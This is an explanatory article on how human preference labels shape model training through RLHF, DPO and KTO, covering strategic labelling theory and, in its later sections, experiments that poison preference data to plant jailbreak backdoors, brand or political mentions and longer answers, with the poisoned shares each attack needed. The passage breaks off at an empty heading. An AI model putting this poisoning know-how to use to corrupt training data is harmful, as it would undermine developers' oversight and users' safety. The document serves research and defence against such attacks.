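# Human labels as feedback for model updates: security, organisational power and the idea of a human in the loop

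## How do people's labels change the next version of a model?

Many AI systems change in response to the judgments of people who review their output. A user presses thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, a contractor reads two summaries and picks the better one, a bank's fraud analyst marks an alert as a false alarm. Each of these judgments is a label. When a developer uses labels to train the next version of a system, the people who gave them are its labellers, whether they did so for pay, as part of a specialist's job or in passing. The organisation that commissions the labels and writes the instructions is the requester. The whole cycle, from output to label to new version, is a learning loop. (Decision review is something else: there a person checks a single output before it takes effect, whether or not any model learns from the verdict.)

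The best-documented loops are those of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result a document generator that reflects the biases of its data. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then uses people's judgments of the model's own answers. Developers use these judgments because few people could write down a rule for what makes a reply helpful, but most can recognise a helpful reply. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) attributes the method's appeal to that ease of recognition.

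### One answer's way through the loop

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic and shows the whole cycle in unusual detail. The researchers hired annotators (paid labellers who work under instructions) through two online job platforms and had them chat with a language model. An annotator typed a request, and the system generated two responses, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two.

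At first, annotators saw two responses taken directly from the model. Later, the system generated a batch of candidates, most often sixteen, and used a scoring model trained on the first round of labels to pick the better ones. Earlier labels therefore influenced which outputs later annotators judged.

The annotator then chose the more helpful and honest response, and the conversation continued from it. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response. The interface also recorded how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. The team discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, whether the preference was just above the cut-off or very strong.

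The next step is aggregation, in which a rule combines several people's labels into one training signal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosopher's study of what annotators' judgments are supposed to contribute, gives majority rule as a typical example when several annotators have judged the same output. In the Anthropic project, each comparison came from one annotator's conversation, so there was usually no vote to count. The labels were combined later and less visibly, by fitting the scoring model to about 160,000 comparisons at once.

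That scoring model, usually called a reward model (Anthropic calls it a "preference model"), then supplied the training signal for the assistant. The assistant was trained on 137,000 prompts from the collected data and another 369,000 written by a language model. Most of the prompts were therefore not written by annotators, and people's judgments influenced training on them only through the reward model's scores.

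Finally, Bai and colleagues released the new version to the same annotators, who began labelling its output. The team repeated this process roughly weekly for about five weeks. Each time they trained a fresh model on the old and new comparisons together, so labels from the first week stayed in the training data for later versions. To test whether the repetition itself helped, they trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, one on first-round comparisons only and the other on an even mixture from all the rounds. Annotators preferred the second, which is fairly good evidence that repeatedly collecting labels and retraining improves the model, at least by the annotators' own standard.

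### Who labels, and what each labeller controls

Three groups do most of the labelling, and they differ in how much of the process each controls. For each label, a person or a program supplies the prompt, some process determines which output is judged, and a person judges it.

| Labeller | Prompt or input | Which output gets a label | The label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Often writes it, as in the project of Bai and colleagues; otherwise the requester supplies it | The system presents the outputs | Chooses under the requester's instructions |
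| Expert reviewer, such as a fraud or security analyst | Comes from outside: customers, network traffic, sometimes the fraudster | The system or a work queue | Gives a professional verdict |
| End user | Writes it | Decides which answers to vote on, and whether to vote at all | Votes under no instructions |

Annotators in the Anthropic project could raise any subject they liked. Casper and colleagues point out that a malicious annotator could use this freedom to plant chosen phrases in the data along with chosen verdicts. Bai and colleagues found that roughly twenty people had produced about 80 percent of their early data. The team selected annotators for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement with the researchers, which averaged about 63 percent, where random choices would agree half the time.

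An expert reviewer has the narrowest control of the three but perhaps the most authority. The analyst did not write the transaction or choose it from the day's thousands, but the requester hired the analyst because few others can tell whether the verdict is right.

End users supply nearly everything themselves. Casper and colleagues expect cost to push companies towards collecting labels from these users for free, which could result in biased or even poisoned data. Poisoning means supplying false or selected training data to change what a model learns. Sometimes the requester does not know who the labellers were. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that developers often get preference data from third parties and cannot always verify its integrity.

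### Letting the system pick what people label

Labelling takes money and attention, so many systems use active learning instead of choosing examples at random. The system selects the examples whose labels should improve it most. The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling. Suppose a fraud detector scores 10,000 transactions in a day and the analysts have time for 200. The system sends them the 200 with scores closest to 50 percent, because a verdict on a transaction already rated at 1 percent would probably add no new information. Another rule, query by committee, trains several models on the same labels and sends people the cases on which the models disagree. A third rule selects the examples whose labels are expected to change the current model most.

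The same idea applies to language models, where requesters can ask people to compare the outputs the reward model is least certain about. Casper and colleagues consider this a helpful way to improve data quality, but warn that the usual measures of a neural network's confidence are unreliable. In the fraud example, if the detector is confident but wrong about some type of fraud, those transactions never reach an analyst, so no label corrects the error. Designers can reduce the problem by also sending people a varied or partly random sample, though analysts then spend some of their time on easy cases.

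Active learning also concentrates influence. A few hundred verdicts near the boundary settle how the system will treat many cases that nobody looks at.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, in place of the next word. Training should make the score high for outputs that labellers would prefer. Labellers mostly provide preference pairs (two outputs for the same prompt, with a label marking the better one) rather than scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices.

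The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the probability of a labeller preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a probability of about 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability.

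Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Each label pushes the gap between the two responses' scores in favour of the chosen response, with a strength equal to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice. The less probable the model had rated a label, the more that label changes the gap.

If a hundred labellers compare outputs A and B for one prompt and 70 prefer A, the pushes from their labels balance when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. At that point, 70 labels each push towards A with a force of 0.3 and 30 labels each push towards B with a force of 0.7, for a total of 21 in each direction. The gap is then ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If ten of A's supporters switch to B, the pushes balance at a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

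Bai and colleagues found that their reward models' probabilities were well calibrated for helpfulness, meaning that people chose the higher-scored response about as often as the gap in scores predicted. On comparisons held back from training, the final reward model picked the same response as the annotator 74 percent of the time for the earliest data and 67 percent for the latest. The later responses were harder to tell apart because they were better and closer to each other in quality.

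### From scores to behaviour

The reward model only scores text, and a further step has to change the assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this would push the assistant into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the assistant as it stood before this stage. The assistant should maximise

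average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets the price of each unit of drift.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in an appendix. The ideal assistant takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. When we compare two answers to the same prompt, the rescaling cancels:

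new odds of A against B = reference odds × exp(gap/β)

Because β sits in the denominator, a small β magnifies the gap. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 as their default, which means that the training multiplies every reward gap by ten before it takes the exponential. The hundred labellers now look like this (the last two columns give the chance of A when the choice is between A and B):

| Labels for A and B | Reward gap | Odds multiplier at β = 0.1 | A's chance if the reference odds are even | A's chance if the reference odds are 1 to 1,000 |
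|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 0.85 | about 4,800 | 99.98% | 83% |
| 60 and 40 | 0.41 | about 58 | 98% | 5% |

When ten people changed their minds, the multiplier fell by a factor of more than eighty, even though a clear majority still favours A. The effect on the new version's answers depends on the reference model. If the reference model was equally likely to produce A or B, the new version produces A almost every time, with or without the ten switches. If it produced A only one time in a thousand, the switches determine whether A becomes the usual answer or stays uncommon. A higher β reduces both multipliers and the gap between them. At 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, the multipliers are only 5.4 and 2.25.

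The effect of switched votes also depends on how the requester combines them. If the requester had first reduced the hundred votes to a single majority label, the ten switches would have changed nothing, since A wins at 60 to 40 just as it does at 70 to 30. But if the vote had been 51 to 49, two switches would have reversed the label.

These multipliers come from an idealised single comparison and are not forecasts. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real runs stop well short of it. Bai and colleagues set their penalty at 0.001, where the formula would give a multiplier with more than 360 digits, but they thought the penalty hardly mattered during most of the training and might be unnecessary. More importantly, a reward model generalises across prompts instead of storing a separate gap for each pair of answers. Ten labels on one question also shift its scores for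 similar questions, and other people's labels on those questions counteract the shift. The ten labels therefore affect more questions than the example suggests, but usually have less effect on any one of them.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods do not train a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They rearranged the formula for the ideal assistant, which derives its probabilities from the rewards, so that it derives the rewards from the probabilities. The reward of an answer is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown constant cancels out.

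DPO treats the change in the probability the assistant gives an answer as that answer's score, and trains the assistant directly until the scores agree with people's choices. For each preference pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and it makes larger adjustments for pairs that the current model still ranks the wrong way round. It does not require training a second model or generating new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives simplicity and greater stability as the main gains. The ideal end point is the same as in RLHF, so the arithmetic of the hundred labellers applies here too. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in RLHF the reward model also scores new answers that no labeller has seen.

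Both methods need pairs, and end users seldom provide them. A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes in its account of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that can use such votes. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the method on a theory from behavioural economics about how people perceive gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO scores an answer much as DPO does, by how far the new model has raised its probability. It then compares that score with a running estimate of how far the model has drifted in general. Training pushes answers with a thumbs-up above this baseline and answers with a thumbs-down below it. The effect levels off at both ends, so an answer that is already far above or far below the baseline contributes almost nothing. A vote that contradicts everything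 else the model has learned tends to have little effect, which is useful if the vote was accidental but harmful if it was a rare, correct objection.

In the original KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues weight a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down equally by default. On most of their tests, they got better results when the positive votes carried at least as much total weight as the negative ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should count for more, but Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving negative votes more weight for tasks such as avoiding toxic language, where preventing bad outputs matters more.

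KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one test it still did so with only 10 percent of the positive examples. However, most of the "votes" in these tests came from splitting existing preference pairs in two. Votes from a live product, where people choose when to click, may well be messier.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a result about disagreement that closely fits the worked example. With labellers split 60 to 40 and β at 0.1, DPO's ideal model will still produce the minority's answer more often if the reference model made that answer more than 58 times as likely as the majority's. They show that a KTO update with equal weights always raises the probability of the majority's answer relative to the minority's. DPO's ideal model also raises it, by a factor of 58. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the theorem compares DPO's final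 model with the direction of a KTO update.

### How much do developers still rely on human labels?

Less exclusively than in 2022, but human labels have not gone away. Two other sources of feedback now stand beside them.

One alternative to human labels is feedback from another language model, which compares the outputs and supplies preferences much more cheaply than paid people. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the judging model applies written principles that people have chosen. Coyne describes AI feedback as a major new trend but still calls RLHF the dominant method. The other alternative is a verifiable reward, where a program tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a piece of code runs as it should. Qualities such as tact are harder to check this way. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes human feedback and verifiable rewards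 as the two main forms of reinforcement learning in post-training, and credits human feedback with versatility and verifiable rewards with precision.

Accounts from 2026 mostly agree that developers still rely on human feedback. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), post-training now often includes synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications or constitutions, while human feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and that one major provider uses Constitutional AI. It also reports little transparency about the process, which is a reason to treat all such statements, including its own, with caution. Developers do not publish what share of the feedback behind a current model came from people, so outsiders have to infer it.

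Some research trains models with almost no new human labels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used language models to score responses during training and frontier models from three vendors to judge the results. This makes it unnecessary for people to annotate every response, but the paper concedes that the judges may share biases that such a test would not reveal. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a larger, cheaper set from an AI. It defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that a human does. Under that definition, human judgments remain the standard even when they make up a small minority of the data.

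People's labels may also affect the next model indirectly. If most providers still train their assistants with RLHF, a language model used as a judge has probably been trained that way too, and its scores reflect some earlier labellers' preferences. Each new label would then count for more as the number of new labels falls.

Critics have raised three objections to this arrangement. The first is a security risk, since hostile labellers may be able to corrupt the model by supplying false labels. The second concerns organisational power. The requester selects the labellers, writes their instructions and decides how their answers are combined, so what looks like the public's judgment may be the organisation's own. The third is that "human in the loop" is too simple a name for a process in which people and models each keep influencing what the other sees and judges.

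## How much can one labeller change, in theory?

A labeller can distort a model without wishing anyone harm. Suppose a doctor who reviews a medical chatbot thinks its answers need slightly more warnings. She expects the other reviewers to care less about this, so she marks down every answer without a warning, including some she thinks are good. She hopes her exaggerated verdicts and her colleagues' milder ones will average out near her real opinion. This is strategic labelling, which means misreporting one's judgment to pull the trained model towards one's preference. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

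### Why exaggeration pays

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simple model of labellers. Every output has measurable features, such as accuracy or length, and each labeller has a private weight for each feature. An output's worth to a labeller is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that labeller's weight for it. The requester gives each labeller a fixed set of comparisons and wants the model whose outputs have the highest average worth across all labellers.

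The training method infers labellers' weights from how consistently they choose, instead of having them state the weights directly. Someone who picks the more accurate answer every time appears to care more about accuracy than someone who picks it three times out of four. Strategic labellers choose as if their weights were different from their real ones.

Kleine Buening and colleagues examine two methods that others designed for labellers who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates everyone's weights and maximises the total worth, while MaxMin-RLHF maximises the worth to whoever is worst off. A case with two labellers is enough to prove that neither method is strategyproof.

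For the method that maximises the total, suppose one labeller values only accuracy and the other only brevity, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. If both labellers are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike brevity as much as the second likes it, their weights for brevity cancel out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

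A lie about a feature that nobody values can do much more damage. In the example from their proof, with round numbers, ten labellers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B is inaccurate and barely friendly (0.01), but it scores 1 for bullet points, which nobody cares about. The eleventh labeller claims a weight of 10 for bullet points. This gives B a reported total of 10 against A's 9.9, so the model learns to give B. The real total falls from 9.9 to 0.01, and the eleventh labeller gains only that 0.01.

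Kleine Buening and colleagues make the real total in their example as small as they like, which shows that a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But the example lets one person report a weight as large as everyone else's combined. If the requester capped each weight at 1, this particular lie would fail, because B's reported total would be only 1.

### The price of a strategyproof method

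Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labellers and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best attainable total in the worst case, and that more data does not raise this limit.

The proof treats the possible answers as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. If a voting rule does not use chance and can produce three or more winners, it is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always decides. Suppose that voter values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while four others value B at 1 and A at 0. The rule picks A, which has a total value of 1, even though B has a total value of 4.99. Adding chance does not solve the problem, because a strategyproof lottery can only mix rules in which one fixed voter decides with rules that choose between two fixed candidates.

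This is a good reason to settle for less than full strategyproofness. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes full strategyproofness as typically too restrictive and instead limits how much a group could gain by misreporting. Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest labels, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think these payments are often impractical.

### A median instead of a mean

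Their own remedy also assumes that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Training can then set each feature separately, using the median of the labellers' weights for it instead of the mean. The table shows the effect with five labellers.

| Reported weights for one feature | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 3.0 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
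| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.74 | −0.1 |

In the second row, the last labeller reports 3.0 instead of 0.6. The mean more than doubles, but the median does not change. This labeller wants a higher value than the median but cannot raise the median by lying, because any report above 0.4 leaves it unchanged and any report below 0.4 lowers it.

The third row shows a drawback of using the median. Suppose the feature is a written description of each image. Three sighted labellers find the descriptions slightly annoying, and two blind labellers depend on them. Everyone is honest, but using the median would remove the descriptions, while using the mean would keep them. The median does not reflect how strongly people care, which is why exaggeration does not affect it. The median in the second row would have been the same if the 3.0 had been sincere.

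In practice the method has to estimate the weights, which it does separately for each labeller, with a margin of error. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, because they can change the sign of a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the possible gain from lying has an upper bound proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

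The guarantee assumes that the features are known and that each labeller's comparisons cover the full range of things the model might do. A requester could ensure this coverage for annotators by choosing which comparisons they label. It seems infeasible for end users who vote a few times a year on answers they choose themselves. The requester also needs to know which labels came from the same person.

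Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the method approaches the best average outcome as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. But the proof relies on the median approaching the mean, which does not happen in lopsided populations. If 60 percent of people have a weight of −0.1 and 40 percent have a weight of 2, recruiting more of them will not make the median approach the mean of 0.74.

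### When labellers always pick their favourite

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about ordinary RLHF in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They study training on pooled labels, where the requester fits one model to everyone's choices without using information about who made them. If the training questions have the same mix as the questions the model will later face, the trained model gives each person the same expected benefit as a lottery that draws a random labeller for each question and follows that labeller's choice.

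If labellers always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, this procedure is strategyproof. Each labeller can only vote for one answer or the other, and a false vote raises the chance of the answer they like less.

The two papers' results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how people answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeller with a reward gap of 1 picks the better answer 73 percent of the time, and would have more influence by picking it every time. Suppose this labeller supplies 4 percent of the labels, roughly the average for the twenty or so people who produced most of Anthropic's early data. Exaggeration would then raise the model's chance of giving the preferred answer by about one percentage point. With a gap of 5, the honest labeller already picks the better answer more than 99 percent of the time and has almost no room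 to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that labellers always gain by exaggerating when answers are probabilistic, and that the problem fades as labellers become more decisive.

It is a little odd to call this misreporting, since an annotator who is asked which answer is better and always names the one they think is better is hardly lying. The "honest" labeller in the theory sometimes picks the worse answer, more often the closer the two answers are, so the theory may count some conscientious work as manipulation.

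The papers also aggregate labels differently. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise use estimates of how strongly people care, so one person can outweigh many. In the pooled model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a labeller's influence cannot exceed their share of the labels. This limit depends on the model reproducing the labellers' vote shares, which corresponds to β = 1 and an even-handed reference model in the formula for RLHF. At β = 0.1, raising an answer's vote share from 50 to 52 percent raises its probability under the ideal model from 50 to about 69 percent, so a labeller could have much more influence than their share suggests when the vote is close.

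Strategyproofness can also lower the total under the lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total when a few people care strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees, as with the image descriptions.

This pattern did not appear in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In those datasets, the strategyproof lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best total. This is encouraging, but the results were calculated from fitted preferences, not from a test of how people would behave if they could influence a model. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

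### Counting the labels an attacker needs

Unlike a strategic labeller, an attacker wants training to produce a particular model and may alter or supply many labels. Theorists of poisoning therefore look for the smallest number of changes that would produce that model, or one within a set distance of it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) counts the existing labels the attacker must flip, while *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) counts the new preference pairs the attacker must add.

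The example of a hundred labellers, 70 for A and 30 for B, shows where the bound on flips comes from. When the model gives A a probability *p*, a label for A pushes it towards A by 1 − *p*, and a label for B pushes it towards B by *p*. Flipping a label from A to B therefore changes the net push by exactly 1, whatever the value of *p*. At an even split, the honest labels' net push towards A is 70 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5 = 20, so an attacker who wants that split has to flip 20 labels.

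Yang and colleagues prove a general version for DPO, using a simplified model with fixed features:

number of flips ≥ (*G* − *ε*) / 2β

Here *G* is how strongly training on the clean data would push the target model away from the target, and *ε* is the remaining push that the attacker can tolerate. The attacker needs more flips when honest labels contradict the target more strongly.

An attacker who can flip any number of labels may still fail, because flips only reverse comparisons already in the data, and the items compared may not differ in the right features. Yang and colleagues show that deciding whether any set of flips would work is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

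They also note that a smaller β weakens each flip, so the attacker may need more of them to overcome a given push. But the honest labels' push also depends on β, so a low β does not necessarily protect the model. In the example of the hundred labellers, if the reference model is even-handed and the attacker wants B to win 99 percent of the time, the idealised formula for RLHF and DPO gives 69 flips at β = 1 but only about 31 at β = 0.1.

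For attacks that add pairs, Nika and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who knows the whole training set-up and can write pairs with any desired difference in features. Their bounds depend on how much clean data there is, how well it covers the features, how strongly training penalises drift and how far the target is from the reference model. The upper bounds, which give a number of pairs sufficient for the attack, grow in proportion to the clean data. Yang and colleagues read this as the number the attacker needs, but the lower bound for DPO weakens as the clean dataset grows and eventually rules nothing out. These theorems therefore do not show that a larger dataset protects a model.

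Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. This comparison relies on an extra penalty for moving the model's parameters, which the original DPO method does not include. Without the penalty, their lower bound disappears.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that attacks may need fewer flipped labels on models with fewer features. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the exact structure of the reward function and can change the preference probabilities directly, which few real attackers could do.

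### From worst cases to real labelling pools

A worst-case theorem proves that a bad case exists but doesn't show how often it occurs. The labeller who lied about bullet points had to know what the other ten labellers cared about and that two answers would nearly tie. Labellers rarely have that information, and many may care more about being paid than about how the model behaves.

In other respects the theorems are too optimistic. Strategyproofness protects only against labellers who act alone. In the table above, any three of the five labellers working together could put the median wherever they liked, and so could one person with three accounts.

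The poisoning bounds also depend on quantities that are hard to obtain for a large language model, such as how strongly the honest labels push against a particular target. The bounds treat the features as fixed, whereas training a real model usually changes them. They also count only labels, while an attacker has to consider the cost of accounts, the time needed and the risk of being caught. Researchers have to run experiments to learn how many false labels would change a real model.

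Finally, a strategyproof method does not guarantee honest labels. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), which studies procedures for pairing members of two groups, notes that people in laboratory experiments sometimes misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. Their honesty seems to depend on how well they understand the procedure. A requester who switched to a median would still have to convince labellers that exaggerating is pointless.

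## How many dishonest labels does it take in experiments?

Researchers test this by acting as the attacker. They take a public collection of labels, alter a small part of it or add a few labels, train a model on the result and compare it with a model trained on the clean collection. The poisoned share is the fraction of all labels that the attacker supplies or alters. Most of these experiments try to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called a trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the attack.

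The number of dishonest labels needed varies widely across experiments. In one paper, a hundred hostile votes changed how a model answered multiple-choice questions, but five thousand had only a modest effect on its free-form answers. The number depends largely on what the attacker controls and how many stages of training the effect has to persist through.

### A hostile annotator

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an annotator who both writes prompts and judges the answers, as annotators did in the Anthropic project. This annotator wants a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies whenever a trigger is present. To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr altered part of Anthropic's published harmlessness dataset, which contains about 42,500 comparisons, and used the dataset to train Llama 2 models (open models from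 Meta) with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained on clean data, it scored the harmless answer higher about 75 percent of the time. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut this accuracy to 44 percent on inputs with the trigger. On inputs without the trigger, accuracy barely changed even with 10 percent poisoned, so a requester who tested the reward model on ordinary data would not have noticed the poisoning.

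An accuracy of 44 percent means that the harmful answer got the higher score in 56 of 100 pairs, which is close to chance. A complete reversal would bring accuracy down to about 25 percent, since it was about 75 percent with clean data. The reward models' accuracy fell to about 30 percent when the poisoned share reached 4 percent. Increasing the share beyond 5 percent made little further difference.

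The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and compared their answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared when 5 percent of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned, and became stronger at 10 percent. Poisoning 3 percent was enough if PPO went through the data twice, but the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about a single harmful topic, but that backdoor had limited effect on other topics.

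### Why the second stage resists

In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker who gets an example into the data writes the words the model learns to imitate. In RLHF, the language model writes its own answers. A corrupted reward model can therefore reward a harmful answer only after the language model has produced one, and a language model that has already learned to refuse rarely does.

A larger poisoned share helps the attacker by widening the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless answers. It also puts the trigger into more of the prompts used in PPO, which gives the language model more chances to produce an answer that the reward model scores highly. This second effect probably matters a lot, because at a share of 4 percent the reward model's ranking of harmful and harmless answers had almost completely reversed, yet the language model still refused. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that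 RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels because honest annotators often disagree, and that this tolerance may weaken the effect of false ones.

An attack on brand names and political subjects supports the first explanation. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who inserts pairs into a public dataset and writes the answers in them. The attacker wants the model to mention a company or group favourably, or unfavourably, in as many answers as possible, without a trigger. The researchers inserted 3,500 pairs into one dataset (1 percent of the total) and 2,000 into another (nearly 5 percent), and also added some of the inserted answers to the fine-tuning data.

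Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model with best-of-N sampling, a simpler alternative to PPO. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model then learns to imitate the chosen answers. An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more frequent and appeared in at least 10 percent of answers. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded. Favourable mentions were easier to plant than unfavourable ones. In ten of the twelve attacks that promoted favourable mentions, these ended up in at least 95 percent of answers, while five of the attacks with unfavourable mentions ended at about 3 percent or less.

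Many of the successful attacks differed from the failures in how often the model produced the mention the attacker wanted before the reward model was used. Whenever the fine-tuned model already did so in more than 5.3 percent of its answers, the attack succeeded. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean model mentions about that often.

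### Could one annotator supply 5 percent?

Rando and Tramèr think that making 5 percent of the labels dishonest might be impractical. But the most active annotators in the Anthropic project each supplied about 4 percent of the early data on average, so one of the busier ones could have supplied 5 percent alone.

Other features of that project would have made the attack harder. Rando and Tramèr assume that PPO reuses the prompts that annotators wrote, and that nobody checks for hostile labels. Anthropic did reuse the annotators' prompts, but a language model had written nearly three quarters of the training prompts. If the trigger had been in 5 percent of the annotators' prompts, it would have been in only about 1.4 percent of the training prompts. The experiments suggest that such dilution matters, though nobody has measured how much in a project of that design.

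### Attacks on length, brands and helpfulness

Some annotators have less control than this and can only choose between two answers the system shows them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested in *RLHFPoison* what such an annotator could do by reversing choices. The goal was to make answers longer, which costs users more where providers charge by length. They flipped 5 percent of the labels in a safety dataset and trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The effect persisted after PPO. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 73 percent of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words).

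When the researchers instead flipped a random selection of the labels that had favoured a shorter answer, the figure was only 57 percent. The random flips also did more visible damage, raising the proportion of harmful answers from 7.4 to 13.7 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for the chosen flips. So it matters a lot which labels are false, but choosing them well required a search through the whole dataset, which a single annotator would hardly ever see. Length is also an easy target because a model's answers vary in length anyway, so PPO always has some longer ones to reward.

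The same attack can affect different models very differently. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, mainly with DPO. One attack altered 3 percent of the preference pairs so that the trigger would make the model mention a particular company or political subject. Averaged over four targets, such mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models in the Qwen-2.5 family were mostly more vulnerable than smaller ones, but in the Yi family the larger model was more robust. A second attack altered 5 percent of the pairs so that the trigger would make answers worse. Helpfulness and obedience to instructions fell sharply, but honesty and truthfulness were less affected.

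Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01 to 5 percent. The logarithm of the frequency of planted mentions rose roughly linearly with the share. For the small model Phi-2 and one company's name, their fitted line implies that each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 2.6. The frequency therefore rises very little at small shares. At 0.5 percent, the fitted lines for that company imply that its name appears in only about 0.1 percent of answers in all three models tested. These lines do not really support the conclusion Fu and colleagues draw from the relationship, that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially.

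DPO has no separate reward model to corrupt, but it too can fail to turn a learned preference into behaviour. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10 percent of the data made two models more likely to express a negative stance towards AI in response to the trigger. The preference carried over only partially to their answers to new prompts. It is apparently easier to teach a model to prefer a given text than to write one like it.

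### Poison in two stages

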